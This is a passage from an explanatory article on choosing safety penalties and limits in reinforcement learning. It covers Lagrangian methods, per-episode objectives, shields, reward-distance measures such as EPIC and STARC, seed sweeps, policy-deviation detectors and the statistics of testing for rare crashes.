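| Ant | plain | 38.7% | 0.0075 |
| Ant | smoothed | 6.7% | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d | plain | 41.7% | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d | smoothed | 13.0% | 0.1154 |

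Harm became steadier because the penalty reacted faster, with the smoothed multiplier moving at least ten times as much as the plain one. Much of the benefit also came from starting early. A smoothed version for Ant that started only when m alone exceeded the full limit was over the limit in 52.9 per cent of updates, which is worse than the plain method. A similar version that started at half the limit was over the full limit in 24.8 per cent. A designer could get some of this benefit by setting the limit below the acceptable level of harm.

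*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the multiplier and adds a separate correction that acts only while harm is above the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The correction is weaker where a small change in the network has a large effect on harm, since a strong correction there would overshoot. Its overall strength is another number to choose, and the experiments used 0.85 for walking robots and 0.3 for robots that navigate around hazards.

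### How close harm ends up to the limit

Despite these problems during training, the final harm is usually near the limit. Belouadah and colleagues set a limit of 25 units of harm on nine simulated robot tasks. The standard Lagrangian method finished with between 22.0 and 30.5 units, and was under the limit on five tasks. Their own method was safer, finishing under the limit on all nine, but it was no closer to the limit and finished as low as 4.8 on one task.

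In results from Yu and colleagues, five robots finished with between 165 and 958 units of harm when there was no limit. With the standard method and a limit of 25, they finished with between 13 and 28. Someone who knew nothing about the robots could have guessed 25 each time and been off by no more than about 12 units, and a fixed penalty weight provides no such forecast.

However, knowing the limit would not have let anyone predict the return. It fell by 46 to 59 per cent, and for one robot, Hopper, the standard deviation across seeds was more than three-quarters of the mean.

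Short training runs give the multiplier less time to adjust, so its starting value can have a large effect. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot arm, using only 20 to 100 policy updates. In a test on one task, the arm succeeded without touching an obstacle in 38 per cent of attempts when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58 per cent when it started at 0.2, and 26 per cent when it started at 0.6. Having to choose the starting value this carefully is close to choosing a penalty weight by hand.

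### Averages and single episodes

Even when training meets a limit exactly, the limit applies only to average harm. Suppose two game characters each kill an average of 0.5 harmless creatures per game. One kills one creature in every second game, and the other kills five in every tenth game. A penalty of any weight deducts the same amount from both on average, and both meet a limit of 0.5. A designer who thinks that good conduct in one game doesn't make up for killing five creatures in another would still want to distinguish between them.

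The objective can do so if it scores each episode before taking the average:

expected objective: score(average return, average harm)

per-episode objective: average of score(return, harm)

When the score is a weighted sum, the two characters score the same. Their scores differ if, for example, a character forfeits its whole return from a game when it kills a second time. The second character then loses its return from every tenth game, while the first loses nothing.

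*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* compares the two kinds of objective in the survival game Craftax. Its designers set three dilemmas. In No Killing, a violation is killing a harmless creature. In Sustainability, it is each unit of wood taken beyond eight per game. In Proportional Force, it is killing a hostile creature more than five squares away. They trained agents in four ways:

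- a fixed penalty of 10 points per violation, under the three regimes described in the first section;
- the same penalty multiplied by a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10;
- a Lagrangian limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per game on average;
- a per-episode rule that tolerates a set number of violations in each game.

The per-episode rule multiplies a game's return by a factor that is close to 1 while violations are within the tolerance and close to 0 above it, then deducts 1 point for each violation. With a tolerance of one, a game with 34 points scores about 33 after one killing and about −2 after two. During training, the agent's reward at each step is the change in this score, so a second killing takes away almost everything the agent has earned. The agent's state includes its running totals because the right action depends on whether it has already killed.

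The study includes 183 training runs, counting controls and variants, each a billion game steps long, with three seeds per setting. It then tested every agent in the same version of the game, without penalties or early endings, and counted all violations over about 2,400 games per setting. The table shows three agents from No Killing with roughly similar returns.

| Training | Mean return | Games with more than one killing | Mean killings in the worst tenth of games |
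|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode rule, tolerance of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

An agent with no penalty scored 37.1 and killed at least once in 95 per cent of games.

The four methods lie along the same frontier on a graph of mean return against mean violations. Both averages depend only on how much time an agent spends in each situation and what it does there, so some weighting of the two already reaches the best trade-offs. A per-episode rule cannot improve on those trade-offs, though it may change how violations are spread across games. The difference between the methods therefore appears only in the violation counts for individual games.

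The large gap between the weighted penalty and the other two methods comes partly from which agents were compared. The weighted agent committed nearly twice as many violations per step as the other two. The study treats its higher return as an advantage, but agents further up the frontier earn more by killing more. A stricter weight gave a return of 32.9 and 1.18 killings in the worst tenth of games, so a weight between the two might have come much closer to the per-episode rule. The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison because it matches the per-episode agent on both return and violation rate. The difference between those two agents is about 31 games in 2,400 versus about 10.

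The gap is wider in Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the Lagrangian agent committed more than one violation in 55 per cent of games, compared with 10 per cent for the per-episode agent. However, an extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points, barely more than the 1 point that the per-episode rule deducted, so the per-episode agent had little reason to use even the one violation it was allowed. One Sustainability run also collapsed, which matters more because there were only three seeds.

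In the third dilemma, the agent attacked from a distance in only about 14 steps per million even without a penalty, so there was almost nothing for a penalty to discourage. Trying to prevent these attacks could still hurt performance. In one variant, the designers fitted the per-episode score to examples of better and worse games instead of writing it by hand. No game in the Proportional Force examples had more than one violation, and the fitted score ranked games with three violations above games with one when the return was high. Agents trained on it scored about 1.5 points less and were no safer.

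The per-episode agent in No Killing killed at least once in 48 per cent of games according to one of the study's two tables, and in 56 per cent according to the other. The 48 per cent may be a typesetting error, since it is also the Lagrangian agent's figure. The discrepancy doesn't affect the share of games with more than one killing.

### Could the designers have foreseen the threshold?

According to the study, a violation in No Killing gains about 2.5 points. The five weights turn the 10-point penalty into 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 points. If every killing gained 2.5 points, the killing would continue unchanged at a penalty of 1 point and stop at 3.

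The prediction was broadly right. The agent still killed in 76 per cent of games with a penalty of 1, but in only 1 per cent with a fixed penalty of 10 and no early ending. However, the penalty of 1, well below the supposed threshold of 2.5, had already cut the rate of killing by more than half, so the change was not a single jump. The stricter agent with a return of 32.9 was also still killing, although the next weight after 0.1 already makes the penalty 3 points, which is above the threshold.

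Killings probably differ in how much they gain the agent, as the car's many chances to overtake do. Based on the violation rates and the number of games, the agent without a penalty seems to have killed a little over twice per game. The agent with a penalty of 1 scored roughly 1.3 points less for each killing it avoided. Eliminating the remaining killings lowered the score by more than 4 points each. Killing the first creature in a game may save a hungry character, while later killings are only convenient.

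The per-episode results fit this. The return did not rise when the designers raised the tolerance from one killing to two and then four. At a tolerance of four, even the worst tenth of games averaged only 2.1 killings. If each killing had earned the agent 2.5 points and lost it only 1, the agent should have used its whole allowance.

Dividing the return lost through compliance, about 6 points, by the number of killings prevented also gives a figure close to 2.5. To make this estimate, a designer would first have to train one agent without a penalty and another that hardly kills. That is far fewer runs than a full sweep, and it would have been enough to rule out a penalty of 1 as a deterrent and to suggest that a penalty of 10 would work.

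One training run without a penalty can partly predict the effect of a Lagrangian limit. If the agent in that run already does less harm than the limit allows, the multiplier should not rise. In the Craftax runs, the multiplier stayed near zero for the loosest limits, as expected.

### From each episode to each action

A per-episode rule can still let an agent take all its permitted risk in one place. A car might drive with exaggerated care on open roads and use up its whole allowance on a single blind bend. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set a limit for every state. Since a continuous road has infinitely many states, they use a neural network to supply each state's multiplier. But because the network generalises, a multiplier that overshoots at the blind bend also rises on the safe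 stretches nearby, which makes the oscillation worse. They counter this by penalising violations without waiting for the multiplier to adjust, and by training the network towards a calculated target for each state.

A shield is a program between the policy and the car that blocks unsafe actions without relying on a penalty. In its simplest form, it holds a list of rules, such as "no overtaking while an oncoming vehicle is within 300 metres". It blocks the actions these rules forbid however large the reward for them, which a finite penalty could not do, so a slightly wrong penalty weight cannot let them through.

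The guarantee covers only what is on the list, and only if the software judges the situation correctly. If it judges an oncoming car to be 400 metres away when it is 200 metres away, the shield lets the car overtake. A list that mentions only collisions would also allow the car to force oncoming drivers onto the verge. The Craftax study points out that the safety comes from the shield rather than the agent. A policy that has always had a shield may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions itself.

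Some dangers can't be listed, so the shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) predicts the results of actions. If the robot is far enough from any hazard, the shield does nothing. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and a learned model predicts where each would lead. The shield subtracts an allowance for prediction error from each action's predicted safety margin, then picks from the actions whose margins are still positive. If no action has a positive margin, it picks the least unsafe one.

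They prove that if the prediction error stays within the allowance for at least a share 1 − δ of the time, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how often no safe action is available. In their experiments they set δ at 2 per cent. Even with ε at zero, a car that makes ten decisions a second could be in an unsafe state once every five seconds without breaking the guarantee. A much lower δ would require larger allowances, which would block more harmless actions.

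The model's accuracy matters most when conditions change. Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots under varying gravity, friction and mass, then tested them with values outside the training range and with more obstacles. The shield updated its model from recent movements. Across three random seeds, the shield combined with a safety term in training gave a better balance of return and safety than the methods without the shield. It had to check actions on 7 to 29 per cent of steps. Kwon and colleagues warn against false confidence in the shield, because the bound may not hold in extreme conditions that the model's data cover poorly. They recommend using a shield as one layer of protection among several.

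### The case for a plain penalty

A fixed penalty requires the designer to choose one number, while a Lagrangian method requires a limit, a starting value, a learning rate and usually a maximum for the multiplier, and the smoother versions add more settings. If the designer wants almost no harm and can set the penalty well above any reward the harm could bring, the Lagrangian method may add little. In No Killing, the fixed penalty of 10 points without early endings gave a return of 31.8 with killings in 1 per cent of games, and the strictest per-episode rule gave 30.9 with practically none. The fixed penalty therefore achieved most of the reduction in killings, and whether removing the last 1 per cent is worth a point of return is a moral question.

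*SafeDojo* argues that a fixed safety weight makes the trade-off too sensitive to the value chosen. But in a test on one task, removing the adaptive multiplier lowered the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision only from 48 to 46 per cent, and raised the share that succeeded with or without one from 60 to 68 per cent. With so little data, it is hard to tell whether the two versions differ.

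Averages are also sometimes the right target. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* gives the example of a power budget, where using less on one day makes up for using more on another. Many of a car's minor harms, such as noise or wasted fuel, can be offset in the same way, so a simple weighted sum suits them.

One weakness of a limit is that it doesn't reward reducing risk any further once the limit is met. Suppose new sensors let the car overtake for 10 points with a crash probability of 0.004, or slightly more slowly for 9.9 points with a probability of 0.001. Both are within the limit of 0.005, so the multiplier falls to zero and the car chooses the faster manoeuvre, taking four times the risk for an extra 0.1 points. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the faster manoeuvre would be worth 6 points and the slower one 8.9, so the car would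 choose the slower, safer one. The designer can use both methods by keeping a moderate penalty in the task reward and adding a limit.

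## How can a designer test what a penalty will do?

The numbers chosen for penalties and limits are guesses until someone tests them. The quickest tests need only the reward function. Comparing the reward for staying parked with the reward for a certain crash, as described earlier, takes minutes. A designer who plans to change a penalty can also measure how much the new reward function differs from the old one before training anything.

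### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Rescaling a reward or adding a potential-based term changes its values but not how it ranks policies, so subtracting one reward from another step by step would be a misleading way to compare them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance that ignores both kinds of change, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

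EPIC first removes any potential-based term. From the reward for each step, it subtracts the average reward for leaving the same state, and it adds γ times the average reward for leaving the next state. A potential shifts the step and these averages by amounts that cancel, apart from a constant. EPIC then takes a large collection of steps and calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted rewards:

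distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together exactly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

One example uses two rewards on a grid of nine squares, where one route passes a "cliff" with a penalty of 4 points. Both rewards have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy under one of them takes a detour that loses a point to stay away from the cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, yet a designer who trained on both in a simulator without slips would have seen no difference.

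Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a designer loses by using the optimal policy for the wrong reward:

lost return ≤ 16K × size of the reward × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how badly the collection of steps under-represents what the two optimal policies do. If one of them takes some step a hundred times as often as the step appears in the collection, K is at least 100. For a car with 100 situations and three actions in each, a collection that contains every conceivable step equally often guarantees only that K is at most 30,000. If K is 30,000, γ is 0.99 and every reward is either 1 or −1, a distance of 0.0001 allows a loss of up to 4,800 points, although no two policies could differ by more than 200.

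The distance can still be a useful guide where the bound is too loose. Gleave and colleagues trained policies to steer an object around a wall to a goal, using several learned rewards and one called Mirage, which they built to defeat the method. Mirage gives a higher reward at a false goal than at the true one and is otherwise identical to the true reward. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on three collections of steps, and the true return of the policy trained on it.

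| Reward used in training | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave −5.2, so a small distance did predict a good policy for the three learned rewards. Mirage had the smallest distance on the first two collections, because random movement rarely reaches the false goal and an expert has no reason to go there. The problem showed up only on the mixture, which often gets past the wall and then strays. A crash penalty poses the same difficulty. If the steps that EPIC uses include no crashes, the distance between a reward with a penalty of 100 and the same reward with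 a penalty of 10,000 is zero.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. This matters less for a penalty that a designer wrote as a formula, because the formula defines the penalty for every input.

### Close rewards, different conduct

If one overtake in a hundred ends in a crash, deducting 1,000 points per crash ranks policies in the same order as deducting 10 points per overtake. EPIC still treats these as different rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so it treats the two penalties as the same. Computing a STARC distance requires information about what follows each action, which EPIC does not need, and the result holds only for the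 environment that information describes. On a road where two overtakes in a hundred end in a crash, the two penalties would no longer be equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between two reward functions is both sufficient and necessary for a small loss. When a designer switches from one policy to another that the second reward ranks at least as high, some return may be lost under the first reward. That loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such pair of policies, it is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. EPIC has neither guarantee when loss is measured this way. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

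These guarantees limit how much return is lost, but behavior can still change. If we treat the choice behind the truck as a single decision, we can calculate its STARC distances exactly. The table uses the scale in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 0.5 means unrelated rankings and 1 means opposite rankings.

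| Change in crash penalty | STARC distance | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 367 | 0.04 | changes from overtaking to waiting |
| 367 to 1,000 | 0.48 | still waiting |
| 6,900 to 7,100 | 0.001 | changes from waiting to parking |

The distance is largest where the best policy stays the same, and smallest where the car no longer drives. This happens because the distance reflects how all the policies compare, including bad ones, whereas the car's behavior depends only on which policy is best. The guarantee still holds. With a penalty of 7,100, a car that waits instead of parking loses only 0.1 points, while the worst policy scores 61 points below the best. Xu proved that when actions tie, even an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch which one is chosen, so a better formula for the distance would not help.

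Estimates are also noisy in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two rewards. The true distance was zero because the rewards differed only by a potential. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order. A designer could use the distance to catch a penalty with the wrong sign, but the noise would hide a change from 300 to 367.

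### Checking a reward against recorded drives

A designer can also ask people which of two recorded drives is better and see whether the reward agrees. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use this kind of check to avoid wasted training. A language model writes many candidate rewards for a racing game, and the procedure scores each one on pairs of earlier drives:

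alignment = (pairs where the reward agrees − pairs where it disagrees) / all pairs

A reward that agrees on 45 pairs out of 50 scores 0.8, and one that ranks at random scores about zero. Only the best-scoring candidates go on to training. This saves time and hardware, since training one production-level agent for this game takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations.

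The preferences in this case came from a model that takes video as input, so the check is only as reliable as that model. The check also covers only the kinds of driving that earlier policies produced. If none of them forced oncoming drivers onto the verge, a reward that encourages this could still get a perfect score.

### Varying the weight and the seed together

To find out what training produces, a designer has to train. A practical start is five penalty weights, each double the last, with five seeds at each weight. All 25 runs should last as long as the final one will, since longer training can change a policy. Suppose the designer counts how many of the five cars at each crash penalty overtake the truck:

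| Crash penalty | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a threshold | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If only the seed matters | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the first row, different seeds give similar results except near the change, so the designer should test more weights between 200 and 400. In the second row, results differ across seeds at every weight, and changing the weight makes no visible difference, so the designer should work on the training procedure.

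A sweep with one run per weight cannot distinguish these cases. If each car has an even chance of learning to overtake whatever the penalty, a sweep of five weights has a one in eight chance of showing a clean switch from overtaking to waiting. With five seeds per weight, the chance of an equally clean switch falls to about one in 8 million.

Five seeds at each weight are enough to detect only very large changes. If half of the ten cars overtake, the chance that all five do so at one weight and none at the next is one in 252. The chance of a split of four against one, or a more extreme one in the same direction, is about 10 per cent.

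For a smaller change in an average, the number of seeds grows quickly. The usual formula for the number needed at each of two weights is

seeds = 15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds / difference to detect)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns language models, works through a case with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. These numbers give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs, not from fluctuations within one run or between test questions.

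Published measurements suggest that 5 points is not unusually large. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) calls seed variance small in its goal-reaching tasks, which have no safety penalty, but the averages it reports correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points. In safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found in *CRAX* that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. They settled on ten seeds.

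Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, directly compared the effect of changing the reward with the effect of training again. They trained simulated cars under a limit on harm, then added a small bonus based on how closely an image of the scene matched descriptions of desirable driving. They counted a test drive as catastrophic if its harm exceeded four times the limit.

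| Traffic and map | Seeds per method | Catastrophic drives, before → after the bonus | Gap between two trainings of the same set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% → 32.7% | 7.5 points |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% → 28.0% | 6.8 points |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% → 19.4% | 8.2 points |

The same small bonus more than doubled catastrophic drives in easy traffic and cut them by over a third in hard traffic, so testing a range of weights in one setting can wrongly predict whether a bonus will help or hurt in another. In medium traffic, the bonus made less difference than retraining did. The improvement in hard traffic was 12.2 points, not much larger than the 11.5-point gap between two trainings that used the same four seed numbers. Some researchers reuse seed numbers across weights to make comparisons fairer, but this gives limited protection against variation between trainings.

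Measuring harm alone would also make the bonus look better than it was. On the hard setting, 28.6 per cent of drives with the bonus caused no harm but earned almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. Some of the cars may have been safer because they drove less. A designer should record task return alongside harm for every run, as well as the harm in each episode, for the reasons given in the previous section.

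The designer still has to pick a weight from the grid. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed rule rather than picking whichever run looks best. Among the weights whose return is not clearly below the return with no penalty, it takes the one with the lowest violation rate. It applies the rule to training tasks and reports results on test tasks. The chosen weight's results are probably also partly due to luck, so running a few new seeds at that weight will give a less biased forecast.

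### One policy for many weights

A grid of 25 runs is quick in a small simulator, but if each run takes ten days, the grid would take 250 days on one set of machines. The designer can instead train the kind of policy introduced earlier, which takes the weights as inputs, and then change them without retraining.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* tested how a car in the CARLA simulator responded to four weights, for speed, comfort, aggressiveness and fuel efficiency. The paper set one weight at each of six levels and drew the others at random, with 20 drives per level. Raising the speed weight increased average speed, and raising the comfort weight reduced speed and jerk. Raising the aggressiveness weight produced harder acceleration. The efficiency weight hardly affected speed, since the car saved fuel by using the throttle more gently.

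Another test used ten seeds, seven routes and 540 combinations of weights. Training a separate policy for each combination and seed would have required 5,400 runs. The cars completed 57 per cent of their routes on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the method can show how driving style responds to the weights even when the driving is mediocre.

The penalties for collisions and leaving the road stayed fixed throughout, so the study doesn't show how the cars would have responded to a different crash penalty. Sisask and colleagues' self-play system and its predecessor, Gigaflow, vary most of the reward's coefficients in the same way, and a designer could include the crash penalty among them.

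Using one network for every penalty setting can hide a threshold. A network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs tends to blur or move a sharp switch, such as the one from overtaking to waiting at a crash penalty of 333. A gradual response in the shared policy is therefore weak evidence that separately trained policies would also respond gradually. The designer can check this by training a few separate policies with penalties on either side of the suspected threshold. Alternatively, the designer can fix the penalty inputs and deploy the shared policy itself, so that the policy inspected is the one in use.

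### Comparing the result with a trusted policy

After training, a designer may not be able to measure the harm that matters, such as political cost or the annoyance of other drivers, but may still notice that a new policy acts differently from one that people have already checked. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the source of the earlier traffic and pandemic experiments, introduces a benchmark for this task, called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy of moderate quality and must classify each of several other policies as acceptable or problematic.

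The detectors run the new policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probability it gives each action with the probability the trusted policy would give that action in the same state. They measure the difference in two standard ways. The Hellinger distance, as the paper defines it, is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over the actions, where p and q are the two policies' probabilities. If one policy overtakes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the distance is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, and in this example it is about 0.37 out of a maximum of 0.69.

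A detector then reduces each drive to one number, either the mean of these differences or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
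|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, probably because policies can differ in more than one way. Suppose two cars agree at 49 checks out of 50 and differ by 0.4 at the other. The mean difference is 0.008, but the differences have a range of 0.4. If the cars differ by 0.4 at every check, the mean is 0.4 and the range is zero. In the pandemic task, the harmful policies stood out by tightening restrictions early, which may have produced a few large differences that the mean diluted. A designer therefore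 can't tell which detector to trust without knowing what kind of misconduct to expect.

Acting differently from the trusted policy is also an imperfect sign of harm, because a policy that drives better acts differently too. The scores are based on few policies. The bottleneck task has nine problematic and three acceptable policies, which make 27 pairs to rank, so ranking one pair differently changes the score by almost 4 points. One of the paper's authors labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which a designer would also have to judge.

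Comparing occupancy measures, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, could also reveal a slow drift in which each action looks harmless. Ma and colleagues use a video model to compare every pair of finished policies, then convert the results into a ranking. This can detect visible misconduct that no one thought to measure, but the model also needs testing. Tetteh and Fleming checked whether scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rose before a simulated racing car hit a barrier. They found no sign of this in the 40 steps before a collision.

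### How many clean trials does rare harm take?

Crashes in a finished policy may be too rare to appear in any of these tests. If the chance of a crash is p per drive, the chance of n independent drives without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A designer who sees no crash in n drives can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 drives without a crash.

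A single crash raises the requirement to about 47,000 drives. To compare two penalties, a designer would need even more, roughly 235,000 drives with each resulting policy, to have a good chance of telling one that crashes once in 10,000 drives from one that crashes twice in 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to training runs with different random seeds. If ten runs all produce careful cars, up to about 26 per cent of further runs could produce reckless ones. With five runs, the figure is 45 per cent. The 30,000 drives are evidence about only one trained policy, so they don't show how a retrained one will behave.

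The drives also have to be independent and typical of the road. If a policy always acts the same way, running the same 100 scenes 300 times each would mostly repeat the same results, so the runs would not count as 30,000 independent trials. Tetteh and Fleming point out that all their driving tests used scenes from the training pool. Clean drives in such scenes would be little evidence of how a policy would handle unfamiliar streets.

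### Concentrating on dangerous moments

Most drives are uneventful, so a designer can save effort by testing only the situations where crashes happen. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 1,000 drives and every crash follows one. The crash rate is then below one in 10,000 drives if the car crashes in fewer than one in ten cut-ins, and about 30 cut-ins without a crash are enough to show that. If there are ten equally common kinds of dangerous situation, 30 crash-free trials of each are enough, for a total of 300 trials instead of 30,000 ordinary drives.

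The saving depends on knowing how often each situation arises. If cut-ins actually occur once in 200 drives, the same 30 clean trials show only that the crash rate is below one in 2,000. The simulated cut-ins must also be as varied and severe as real ones, and the list of situations must be complete. Recorded traffic, like the data Li and Okhrin used to test their ethical driving system, can help estimate the frequencies, but it contains few dangerous moments, so the most important frequencies are the hardest to estimate.

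A computer can also search for failures. It might vary the speed of an oncoming car, the moment a pedestrian steps out and the grip of the road, keeping the changes that bring the car being tested closer to a crash. This can find failures in an hour that random driving would take years to encounter. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, but to estimate how likely it is, the designer has to correct for the search. If the simulator makes drivers brake suddenly 100 times as often as they really do, a crash caused by one sudden stop should count as a hundredth of a crash. To make that correction, the designer again needs to know how often real drivers brake suddenly.

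A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the failure may depend on conditions the search couldn't vary or be of a kind it wasn't designed to detect. For example, the car that forces oncoming drivers onto the verge rarely touches another vehicle, so it could appear to be one of the safest cars on the road even after weeks of searching for collisions.
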